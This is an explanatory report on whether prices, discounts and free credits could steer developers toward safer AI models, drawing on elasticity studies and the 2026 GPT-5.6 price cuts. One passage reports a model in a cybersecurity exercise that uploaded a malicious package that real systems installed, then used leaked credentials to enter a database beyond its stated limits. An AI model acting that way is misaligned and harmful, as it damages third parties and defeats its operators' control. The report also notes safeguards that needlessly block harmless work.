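# Can compute credits and pricing steer developers toward safer AI models and configurations?

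## How models are priced and what counts as a safer choice

Most companies that put AI into their software rent a model instead of training their own. Labs, the companies that train models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, let outside software send requests to their models through an API (application programming interface) and charge for each request. Developers, the people or firms that build this outside software, can choose among hundreds of models, which differ in price, safeguards against harmful output or action, and the settings under which they run.

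Because developers pay by use, whoever controls the price could try to influence which models and settings they choose. A lab could charge less to developers who leave its filters on. A cloud company could offer free computing credits that work only with models that have passed a safety test, and a government could subsidize safer options or put a surcharge on riskier ones. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly. A search in December 2026 found no published trial of a model discount conditional on safety. The evidence therefore has to come from similar cases, and interpreting them requires knowing how billing works and what "safer" can mean.

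### From a request to a bill

When a customer types a question to a customer-support assistant, the developer's software adds the company's policies and sends the whole text to a model. The model processes the text and produces its answer as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Each call also returns a count of the tokens used, as the payments company Stripe explains in *Tokens and pricing*. OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the count in each category (input, cached input, output) by that category's rate and adding the results.

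GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same two rates as Astra's. Output costs more because a model writes its answer step by step but takes in the prompt in a single pass, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of model use on two large marketplaces. Cached input, which is text kept from an earlier request that needs no fresh processing, costs $0.40 per million tokens on Astra.

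Suppose each support request contains 8,000 cached tokens of company policy and 2,000 new tokens, and the answer is 1,000 tokens long. On Astra, the cached tokens cost $0.0032, the new tokens $0.016 and the answer $0.04, for a total of about 5.9 cents. The same request costs about 1.5 cents on Sol. At 100,000 requests a month, the developer pays $5,920 for Astra or $1,480 for Sol, excluding the small charge for storing the cached text. If Astra were the safer model, it would need a 75 percent discount to match Sol's price.

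Sellers depart from these list prices for many reasons. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible requests that can wait two hours and 40 percent off those that can wait eight, and adds 10 percent for processing in a particular region. Anthropic charges double for a faster mode. Vercel, which resells access to many models, often sells some below list price to every customer automatically. None of the discounts on OpenAI's list depends on a safety setting. The closest thing to a safety discount may be one that rewards a behavior unrelated to safety. Demirer and colleagues report that the reseller OpenRouter takes 1 percent off for developers who let it count their calls in its public popularity rankings.

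A credit, by contrast, is a prepaid allowance that a lab or cloud company gives a developer to spend only on its own models or computing services. The list price does not change, but the developer pays nothing until the credit runs out. A $1,000 credit at OpenAI would cover about 17,000 of the Astra requests above or about 68,000 of the Sol requests. It encourages the developer to use OpenAI, but it does not favor the safer of OpenAI's models unless OpenAI restricts what it can buy. Governments can similarly offer vouchers, which are subsidies that pay part of a firm's bill for models or computing.

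Two more kinds of company, hosts and aggregators, can act as intermediaries between the lab and the developer. A host runs the model on its own computers. A developer can buy access to Claude Fable 5.2, for example, from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, sells access to many labs' models through one interface. According to OpenRouter's *Pricing*, its customers pay in advance, each request draws down their balance, and OpenRouter charges a fee of 5.5 or 8 percent on each top-up, depending on the plan.

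### Three choices that a price can influence

Choosing between Astra and Sol means choosing a model, and the largest price gaps are between models. Some models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, with or without safeguards. Others are closed, available only through the lab or hosts it licenses. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar scores on ability tests. Yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about 45 percent in August 2025 and fell to 25 percent by December. Most use stayed with the more expensive closed models, even though the price gap was far larger than any plausible safety discount.

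Developers evidently also pay to avoid interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. A safeguard that stops harmless work makes the safer product less attractive, as a higher price would. Anthropic said its September 2026 update would cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85 percent, which would make a safeguarded model more attractive at any given price per token.

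Developers choose a host separately from the model, since several companies may run the same one. OpenRouter lists Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at input prices from $0.10 per million tokens at DeepInfra to $1.04 at Together. Prices for closed models barely vary between hosts, because the lab's contracts generally fix them. Discounting a closed model therefore requires the lab's consent, while any host can cut its price for an open-weight one. Hosts can also differ in their data policies, and the cheapest may run a compressed version of the model without the developer noticing.

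Software often makes this choice instead of a person. By default, OpenRouter's software picks among the cheaper reliable hosts and weights each one by one divided by the square of its price, so a host that charges $1 is nine times as likely to get a request as one that charges $3. A host that cuts its price by 10 percent raises its weight by about 23 percent.

The remaining choice is the configuration, meaning the filters, logging, data retention and tools a model runs with. In June 2026 Anthropic released what its system card calls "two configurations" of one new model. Claude Fable 5, for general sale, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and redirect those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos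 5* (2026) lists the same price for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so access depended on vetting rather than price.

Other settings are optional. OpenAI recommends but does not require "safety identifiers", labels that let it block one abusive end user instead of the developer's whole organization. A discount looks most promising for settings like this one, since the developer keeps the same model and the seller can check in its own records whether the setting is on.

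### Why "safer" has no single scale

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also show how much two meanings of safety can differ. The first is resistance to misuse, which means refusing or blocking harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner sent it, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards. The second is how the model itself behaves as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

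The same underlying model behaved badly during a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5, running without cyber filters, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. Fable 5's filters would have blocked the attack. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. Still, Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release, and it says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

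A model's conduct matters more once it can act. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it cannot recall an email or restore a deleted file. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.06 for carrying out harmful requests, on a scale where 1 is worst. But on another test, Gemini broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in pursuit of a target in 45 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for Claude.

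Safety tests can disagree about which models are safest, so a discount tied to one test score would depend on the choice of test and add a motive to exploit the disagreement. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety tests and got three different rankings. The small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a discount based on it could reward incompetence.

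Wang and colleagues also found that a model can outscore some others on the R-Judge test without judging anything. In this test, a model labels records of agent behavior as safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught). A model that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, here p = 0.527. Its F1 is then 2p/(1 + p), or 0.690, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models with valid results.

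Rankings are of some use in deciding which models should get a discount. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under many combinations of test and scoring method. One model stayed among the three safest throughout. Models in the middle had the least stable positions, and one of them moved across nine places. A discount program could probably use such rankings to exclude the worst models, but it could not fairly use them to set a cutoff in the middle, where most disputes about eligibility would arise.

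### What a safety discount would have to achieve

Economists measure the response to a price with the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity bought ÷ percentage change in price

Suppose a lab sells 100 million tokens a month of a relatively safe model at $10 per million. It cuts the price to $9, and sales rise to 115 million. Quantity rose 15 percent and price fell 10 percent, so the elasticity is −1.5, though writers often drop the minus sign. When elasticity is greater than 1 in absolute value, a small price cut increases customers' total spending.

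The discount can be poor value even if elasticity is large. The lab gave up $1 per million tokens on 115 million tokens, or $115, but customers would have bought 100 million of those tokens anyway. Additionality, the share of the subsidized behavior that would not have happened without the subsidy, is 15 out of 115, or 13 percent. The extra use also doesn't all improve safety, because some of it may not replace use of a less safe model. If only 5 million tokens moved from a less safe model, the lab paid $23 for each million moved, more than twice the model's full price.

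For a safety discount to work, then, five things have to hold.

1. The price has to move the choice. More than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues observed on Microsoft's cloud used a single model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90 percent of their use on one. Firms this settled may ignore a small discount.

2. Somebody has to be able to measure safety well enough to decide who gets the discount, and in a way that sellers and developers cannot easily game. Checking that a filter is on is much easier than ranking models.

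3. The change has to outlast the discount, or the subsidy never ends. Here the speed of the market cuts both ways: none of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. A preference for one safe model may be obsolete within months, though a habit of leaving filters on could carry over to the next.

4. The added use has to come from less safe options. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took its use almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and barely touched rival labs' models. That was a new release and not a price cut, but a discount could run into the same pattern.

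5. Growth in total use must not cancel the gain. In the example, 5 million tokens moved from a less safe model, and the other 10 million might be entirely new use. Call the harm per million tokens H on the less safe model and h on the discounted one. The move prevents 5 × (H − h) of harm and the new use adds 10 × h, so total harm falls only if H is more than three times h. The sum leaves out whatever good the new use does, and it assumes that harm rises in step with tokens, which a single catastrophic misuse would not.

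## How developers responded to the GPT-5.6 price cuts of 2026

In late July 2026, the prices of two new OpenAI models on OpenRouter fell by 60 and 90 percent within four days. The discounts had nothing to do with safety, but they offered a chance to see whether developers change models when prices change, as they must for a safety discount to work. Such chances are rare because labs seldom change the prices of closed models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of nearly three years of OpenRouter sales, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that fewer than one in twenty closed models have a list price change in a typical month.

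### Two price cuts at once

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three versions. Sol was the most capable, Terra a mid-range model for everyday work, and Luna the fastest and cheapest. At launch, Sol cost $5.00 per million input tokens, Terra $2.50 and Luna $1.00, with output tokens at six times those rates, according to a price table in VeitB's *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

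From July 27 through August 14, OpenAI offered OpenRouter's customers a 50 percent discount on Terra and Luna. On July 30 it also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company attributed these cuts to more efficient models and serving systems. Axios, in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

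For OpenRouter's customers, the discount applied on top of the list-price cut. Luna's list price fell to 20 cents per million input tokens, and the discount halved that to 10 cents, 90 percent below the launch price. Terra's fell to $2.00, and the discount brought it to $1.00, 60 percent below the launch price. Sol stayed at full price until August 17, so its use before then gives a rough idea of what would have happened without a discount.

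OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily token use during the 19 days of the discount with the 19 days before it. Luna's use rose 13.8-fold and Terra's 5.6-fold, while Sol's rose about 11 percent, from 71.2 billion tokens a day to 79.1 billion. Terra and Luna started from a small base, growing together from 0.7 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter to 7.8 percent. Other labs' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's remaining models fell by 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from other labs.

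A lab's share can fall while its use grows, so the shares don't show that three quarters of Terra and Luna's new tokens came from other labs. OpenRouter reports that use of most other large labs' models rose over the same weeks, with Anthropic's an exception. Suppose OpenRouter handled 1,000 tokens a day before the discount and 1,100 during it, which would fit its statement that OpenAI's volume nearly doubled. Other labs' tokens would then have risen from 929 to 964, even though their share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 percent. Terra and Luna would have gained 79 tokens. Some of those might have gone to other labs without the discount, but the shares don't show how many.

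More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days after it ended, 32 percent of them used the models again, and 18 percent used them at or above their earlier pace. OpenRouter removed churned accounts before counting, which probably raised both figures. Total daily use of the two models still rose to an average of 1.38 times its level during the discount, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to a few very large customers. Keeping a handful of heavy users can therefore matter more than keeping most customers if the aim is to shift token use, but losing two thirds of customers within a week is a poor result for a policy meant to get many small companies onto safer software.

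### How strong the response was

The percentage formula for elasticity breaks down when changes are this large. Luna's tokens rose 1,280 percent as its price fell 90 percent, which gives an elasticity of −14. Going the other way, from the discounted price back to the launch price, use would fall 93 percent as the price rose 900 percent, which gives −0.1. Natural logarithms avoid the problem because they give the same answer in both directions:

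elasticity = ln(quantity after ÷ quantity before) ÷ ln(price after ÷ price before)

Luna: ln(13.8) ÷ ln(0.10) = 2.62 ÷ −2.30 = −1.1

Terra: ln(5.6) ÷ ln(0.40) = 1.72 ÷ −0.92 = −1.9

Both estimates are above 1 in absolute value, so customers spent more in total despite the lower price, about 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra. Both stay above 1 after small corrections. For the first three days customers got only the 50 percent discount, and allowing for that raises the estimates to about 1.3 and 2.0. Subtracting Sol's growth lowers Terra's to about 1.8 and leaves Luna's at 1.1.

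A more serious problem is that the models were only 18 days old when the discount began. Zhang and colleagues found that a new leading model's share of the tokens in a typical application keeps rising for about four weeks, as developers test it and switch. Use of Terra and Luna would therefore probably have grown in August without the discount. If it would have doubled for each model, Terra's estimated elasticity falls from 1.9 to 1.1 and Luna's from 1.1 to 0.8. Sol came out on the same day and its use barely grew, which suggests a smaller launch effect, though developers may have tried Sol first because it was the most capable version.

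When the discount ended on August 15, the prices of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter doubled, and daily use rose by 38 percent. The same formula then gives +0.46, which would implausibly mean that developers bought more because the price had risen. Other factors, such as general growth and those few large customers, evidently had a large effect on use in these weeks, and some of them could have inflated the July figures too.

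Developers also responded surprisingly quickly. According to Zhang and colleagues, only a third of the adjustment to a change in price or competition happens within three weeks, and half within about five and a half, because developers have to test a model on their own work before relying on it. If Terra's 19-day response were only a third of the full effect, its eventual elasticity would be far higher than any other estimate for this market. It seems more likely that a very large discount on a new model draws a burst of experiments, many of which end quickly. The low customer retention fits this explanation.

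Still, Sol's discount clearly increased its use. On August 17 OpenAI gave Sol its own 50 percent discount on OpenRouter, and use jumped immediately. Sol was more than five weeks old by then, so launch growth is a weaker explanation. But the discount also makes the follow-up on Terra and Luna unreliable, because it covered four of the six days and may have drawn some of their users to Sol.

The follow-up also did not test what happens when a subsidy ends and the old price returns. After August 14, Luna still cost 80 percent less than at launch, and Terra 20 percent less. Developers who stayed with Luna may have been responding to a permanent price cut rather than forming a habit. The case for a safety discount would require evidence that developers keep using a model out of habit after the discount ends.

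OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere, and many firms rely on a single model. The elasticities for Terra and Luna are therefore probably near the upper limit of what a safety discount could achieve across the whole market.

### What other estimates measured

Demirer and colleagues approached the question with a regression on 32,539 daily observations from 2025. Each observation was the use of one open-weight model at one host. They estimated:

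log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(speed) + β₃ log(delay) + β₄ log(context length) + model-and-day effect + model-and-host effect + error

Here β₁ is the price elasticity, delay is the wait for the first token, and context length is the longest text the host accepts. The model-and-day effect controls for anything that made a model more popular on every host on a given day, such as a good review. The model-and-host effect controls for a host's lasting advantages, such as a reputation for reliability. With these controls, β₁ shows whether a host that lowers its price for a model gains tokens from that model's other hosts.

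The estimated effect of price on use was −0.55 with a control only for the date. This understates the effect because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. The estimate was −1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model and −1.11 (standard error 0.22) with the full equation.

These last two figures resemble Luna's, but they measure switching between hosts rather than between models. A developer who moves Llama to another host keeps the same model, with the same refusals and conduct, although the host's filters or data policy may differ. Sometimes OpenRouter's software picks the host instead of the developer, and its inverse-square rule alone would produce an elasticity near −2 for a small host. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sensitivity they measured may come from the software.

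Switching between models seems to respond less to price. When Zhang and colleagues compared closed and open-weight models that differed in price but had similar ability, speed and other traits, they found an elasticity of about −0.7. This understates price sensitivity if expensive models have advantages the controls miss. They also followed closed models for sixteen weeks after a change in list price and estimated a full response of −0.87, though the data are consistent with values from −0.36 to −1.49. They note that none of these estimates came from a price experiment.

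Elasticities below 1 are also odd because a seller facing such demand could raise its price, lose few customers and earn more. Zhang and colleagues calculated from labs' profit margins that elasticity should be between 1.4 and 1.9 if labs set prices to maximize profit. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, suggests that labs may be keeping prices low to attract developers and make it harder for them to switch later. That would explain why the measured elasticities are lower, but Lisk's data cannot confirm it.

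Developers respond much more to a model's ability than to its price. By Zhang and colleagues' main estimates, a model that falls a tenth of a standard deviation behind on their ability scale would have to be about a third cheaper to keep the same share. The leading models improve by that much in roughly five weeks, so a lab that delayed a release by five weeks for extra safety testing could need a discount of about 33 percent to make up for it, if customers noticed nothing else.

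In his undergraduate thesis, Lisk studied which models lose users when another gets cheaper. Individual models' prices hardly changed during his 27 weeks of data, from August 2025 to February 2026, so he combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one lab's most capable models or its cheapest ones. He then divided the products into open-weight and closed groups and estimated a nested logit, a model of choice in which products within a group can be closer substitutes than products in different groups.

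The average own-price elasticity of a product was −0.78. Cross-elasticity, the percentage change in demand for one product when another's price rises by one percent, was 0.126 between products of the same type (closed or open-weight) and 0.008 between products of different types. A 10 percent price cut on one closed product would therefore reduce use of another closed product by about 1.3 percent, but use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1 percent.

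The gap between the groups depended less on the assumed market size than the −0.78 elasticity did. OpenRouter's data exclude people who buy models elsewhere or not at all, so Lisk had to assume the size of the whole market. When Lisk reduced that assumption from twice OpenRouter's volume to one and a half times, the elasticity moved to −1.10, but the ratio between the groups was nearly unchanged. At three times OpenRouter's volume, the method stopped giving valid results. The price of a combined product can also change merely because customers shift toward its cheaper members.

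*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found the weakest response to price. It compared average price and use across models, and a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. But the models were very different products. GPT-4 cost about $34 per million tokens and had roughly four times the use of Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model that cost 5 cents. Cutting GPT-4's price could still have increased its use a lot.

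The studies disagree mostly because they compared different things. Two hosts of the same model offer nearly identical products, so a small price difference can lead developers to switch. Two different models are harder to swap because they differ in ability and in how people are used to using them, and the only close substitute for all models together is doing the work another way. Price elasticity therefore shrinks as the comparison widens. The GPT-5.6 discounts look like an exception, probably because the price cut was huge, it came with two new models, and the customers like to experiment.

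Developers also weigh price against factors that no study measured well. These include reliability, support, privacy and a lab's safety policy, according to the blogger whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Some developers may therefore already pay more for a safer model, and a discount would subsidize a choice they had already made.

### What it would cost to move a token

The Terra figures give a rough estimate of what a safety discount would cost. Suppose Terra were the safer choice and a sponsor, such as a government, paid for the entire 60 percent cut. A request the size of the customer-support request described earlier costs 2.2 cents at Terra's launch prices, so the sponsor would pay 1.32 cents of it. For a company making 100 of these requests a day, the sponsor would pay $1.32 a day.

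If the company's use grows like Terra's, it now makes 560 requests a day and the sponsor pays $7.39. Of these requests, 460 are additional, which comes to 1.6 cents each, or 0.73 of the list price. The general formula, with d for the discount and R for the ratio of new to old use, is:

cost per additional token, as a share of list price = d × R ÷ (R − 1) = 0.60 × 5.6 ÷ 4.6 = 0.73

Additionality is high here, at 82 percent, but the sponsor wants tokens that would otherwise have gone to a less safe model. If three quarters of the additional tokens came from other labs, and half of those from less safe models, only 37.5 percent of the additional tokens count. Each additional token costs 0.73 times its list price, so each token moved to the safer model would cost about 1.95 times its list price (0.73 / 0.375), or 4.3 cents per request.

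Several of these assumptions are generous. The calculation credits the discount with all of Terra's growth and treats the three-quarters figure, which describes shares, as a count of tokens. The "half" is invented, because nobody recorded which models Terra's new users had left or how safe those models were. If Terra's use would have doubled without a discount, the cost per token moved rises to 2.5 times list price. If half of the additional tokens were new use rather than use moved from other models, it rises to 3.9 times. The estimate could also be too high, because OpenAI attributed its 20 percent list-price cut to lower costs, and a sponsor might not have had to pay for that part.

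The result depends heavily on elasticity. This table applies other estimates to the same 60 percent discount and keeps the 37.5 percent assumption.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Use after the discount | Cost per token moved, as a multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, Terra | −1.9 | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, list-price changes | −0.87 | 2.2 times | 2.9 |
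| Lisk, combined products | −0.78 | 2.0 times | 3.1 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, across models | −0.06 | 1.06 times | 30 |

The last row is surely too pessimistic, for the reason already given. The middle two rows are more plausible for an established model, and at those prices a sponsor could buy the tokens outright three times over.

Discounts are even less cost-effective if "less safe" means open-weight and the discounted model is closed. Open-weight models served about a quarter of the tokens in Lisk's data. His cross-elasticities imply that, for a closed product with a tenth of the market, only about one in forty of the tokens it drew from other models would come from open-weight ones. At Terra's cost per additional token, each token drawn from an open-weight model would cost the sponsor about 29 times list price. A discount would be much better at moving developers between closed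 models, or between settings of the same model.

A lab could offer the same discount for far less than a government could, because it gives up profit instead of paying cash. Zhang and colleagues put the median gross margin on models at 73 percent at list price. If Terra had that margin, each dollar of use before the discount cost OpenAI 27 cents to serve and earned it 73 cents of gross profit. At 60 percent off, the same use would bring in 40 cents and earn 13 cents. With 5.6 times as much use, gross profit would again be 73 cents, so the discount would cost OpenAI nothing apart from sales lost by its other models. With an elasticity of 0.87, use would only slightly more than double and gross profit would fall by about 60 percent.

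### When a discount adds use

Some of Terra's additional tokens probably went to work that no model had done before. Suppose a company would gain one cent from having a model summarize each incoming email. The job is not worth doing at 2.2 cents a request, but it is at the discounted 0.88 cents, so the company starts sending thousands of requests. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes this as new work crossing a "participation threshold".

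Existing software can also use more tokens for the same job. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model of the market, developers respond to a lower price by letting the AI reason longer, call more tools and read more text. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a similar pattern among users of very cheap models, who ran longer prompts and more repetitions.

Economists call this growth in use a rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it, as William Stanley Jevons described in 1865 for coal and steam engines. If an AI model needs half as much computing for each token, total computing rises only if token use more than doubles, which requires an elasticity above 1 for the whole market. Demirer and colleagues doubt that this happens in the short run. Their estimates for single hosts are barely above 1, and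 the market figure must be smaller because much of the use a host gains comes from other hosts. They leave open whether years of falling prices could have a larger effect as firms find new uses.

The spending increases on Terra and Luna do not establish a Jevons paradox either, since part of the gain was spending that moved from rival models. But a safety discount can backfire without one. The discount lowers the model's price without lowering the cost of running it, so every additional token requires more computing, and any new use adds some risk.

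After two earlier releases, developers seem to have added new use more than they switched from other models. Demirer and colleagues compared the 20 days before and after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model, in February 2025. Total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, with little visible loss for others. xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 followed the same pattern, although whoisnnamdi points out that it was at times free. Even a free model, then, may not reduce developers' use of the alternatives. These simple before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out that use of other models would have grown faster without the new releases.

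Under the harm formula from the previous section, if a quarter of Terra's additional tokens were new use and the rest split as in the cost example, total harm would fall only if the less safe models caused more than 1.9 times as much harm per token as Terra. If half were new use, those models would have to cause more than 3.7 times as much. A large difference in safety could be enough, but a slightly better score on a refusal test would not.

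A sponsor could limit the rebound by capping discounted tokens at a developer's past use, so that developers get the discount for switching models but not for using more tokens. A lab could instead raise the price of its less safe option while lowering the price of the safer one, which keeps the average price about the same. However, a developer on OpenRouter can avoid the surcharge by changing one line of code to switch to another lab's model.

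## Free credits for startups and whether they lock developers in

Developers who can switch models by changing one line of code are hard to retain with a discount. Labs and cloud companies also try to win developers earlier, by giving free credits to startups that are still designing their products. These credits can be worth far more to a startup than any discount on a price list. If developers tend to keep the model they started with, credits for a safer model could lead them to keep using it after the credits run out.

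### The competition for startups in 2026

In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered every startup in Y Combinator's program $2 million in credits in exchange for shares. Y Combinator is a Silicon Valley firm that invests in new companies and coaches them. Anthropic raised its own offer to the same startups from $30,000 to $500,000 and asked for no shares. OpenAI then offered $500,000 without asking for shares, and still offered another $1.5 million in exchange for them.

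The figures come from a Wall Street Journal article of July 2026, which also ran in The Currency as *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power*. Summaries of the article differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic acted first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* describes Anthropic's increase as a reply to Altman. A longer summary in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), cites an Anthropic spokesperson who said the increase began at about the same time.

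Google Cloud offers startups up to $500,000 in credits, early access to its Gemini models and occasional meetings with Google DeepMind's engineers. Some founders told the Journal that their competing offers totaled more than $3 million, roughly what an American startup raises in its first large funding round. Hans Ibarra, who is building a voice product, said a founder without such credits would have to raise money to buy the same computing.

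Y Combinator admits about 200 companies four times a year. If all 800 took $500,000 in credits from each of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs would together give away $800 million a year at list prices. At the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues estimated, honoring those credits would cost the labs about $216 million, or less if some expired unused.

Cloud companies have given startups free credits for much longer. Sherin Shibu, a reporter at Entrepreneur, wrote in 2024 that Amazon had given startups more than $6 billion in credits over ten years and planned to offer $500,000 to companies in one Y Combinator group. Google's limit was then $350,000. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to splurge $230M on free cloud credits for generative AI startups* (2024), Amazon set aside $230 million for generative AI startups that June, when it was already giving about $1 billion a year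 to startups of all kinds. Amazon evidently thinks the credits earn back what they cost, though it may also keep giving them because its rivals do.

Startups outside the famous accelerators get much less. In October, Anthropic announced a wider program that offers $1,000 in credits and a free year of Claude Team, its subscription for groups (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*). To qualify, a company must have started within the past five years or raised money within the past two, according to the Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic надає стартапам безкоштовний рік членства в Claude Team*.

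### How a credit differs from a price cut

Startups often receive credits before they have a product. Touchmark, a startup that Y Combinator accepted in May, had $1 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic before the summer program began. At that stage, a startup has written few instructions for a particular model and has few tests to repeat, so choosing one lab over another takes little work. Price cuts usually reach developers after they have tailored their instructions to a model and tested them.

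A credit makes additional requests free only if the startup can't use it all before it expires. The customer-support company from the earlier example makes 100,000 requests a month, which would cost $5,920 on GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $71,000 a year. If it had a $500,000 credit that expired after a year, it could not spend the whole amount in time, so an additional request would cost it nothing. A $30,000 credit would run out after five months, and a $1,000 credit after five days. With either of these, every additional request would use up credit the company would otherwise spend later, so each request would really cost the full 5.9 cents. The credit would then work like a gift of money that the company can spend at only one lab.

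A credit too large to use up also removes the price differences between a lab's own models. Astra normally costs four times as much as Sol, but both are free to a company with $500,000 in OpenAI credits. Such a company will probably choose the more capable model for everything. That helps if the most capable model is also the safest, but does harm if that model has the most dangerous abilities.

Free credits can influence a developer's choice between labs more than any discount, because even a rival that cuts its price by 90 percent still charges something. Christopher Acker, whose company SuperPenguin helps firms track their AI spending, told the Journal that he would take an expensive Anthropic model he had credits for over a cheap Chinese model he had to pay for. But Touchmark had credits from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so price gave it no reason to prefer either one. When labs match each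 other's credits, developers choose between them by ability and convenience, and the credits only steer them away from sellers that offer none.

Free credits also encourage developers to make more requests. Touchmark co-founder Ilia Bolgov said the credits gave his company a good while to use as many tokens as it could. At a Y Combinator event, staff from labs including OpenAI and Anthropic advised founders on how to get the most from their credits, for example by having an AI agent repeat a task until it reaches a set goal. The rebound effect could therefore be larger than with a price cut, and much of the extra use would come from agents that work with little supervision.

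When the credit runs out or expires, the price jumps from zero to the full list price. The GPT-5.6 discount was not a test of that change.

### Whether developers stay

No lab or cloud company seems to have published the share of startups that stay after their credits end. The available evidence covers developers in general, most of whom probably never received large credits.

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that relied on a single model fell from over 75 percent in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025. A substantial share of the other firms sent at least 15 percent of their use to a second model. These figures are weak evidence about loyalty to a supplier. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that replaced one with another usually stayed with the same lab. A firm that used one model on Azure and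 also bought Claude through Amazon would still have counted as using one model.

The figures are more useful for judging how much of a firm's AI use a safety condition would cover. If a firm sends 90 percent of its tokens to one model, a condition on that model covers most of that use. But the firm may send the other 10 percent elsewhere because the main model's safeguards block those requests.

On OpenRouter, developers change labs often. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and that about four fifths of the lost share goes to newer versions from other labs. They examined 277 applications and found that the decline happened entirely because applications replaced the model, not because the applications using it lost business. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than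 the rest.

Their estimate of the speed of migration comes from a model in which developers close part of the gap each week:

ln(share this week) = ρ × ln(share last week) + (1 − ρ) × ln(share developers are moving toward)

Here ρ is the fraction of the old position that remains after each week, estimated at 0.88. Suppose credits had doubled a model's share, and developers responded to the end of the credits as quickly as to other changes. After 13 weeks, 0.88¹³, or 19 percent, of the gap in log share would remain, leaving the model's share 14 percent above its level before the credits. After a year the difference would be too small to measure. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model thoroughly to move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

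Labs also withdraw old versions, the median one after 16 months, so even a loyal startup soon has to test a replacement. A credit could at most create a preference for the lab, and that preference looks weak on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much more readily developers replace a version with another from the same lab, on a scale where 0 means no such tendency and values near 1 mean they hardly ever leave the lab. Their estimate was 0.21, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.39.

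By contrast, fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Providers charge fees to move data out, their services have different features and interfaces, and staff trained on one cloud may not know another. A startup that builds its databases and software on Google Cloud because of a credit may therefore stay for many years.

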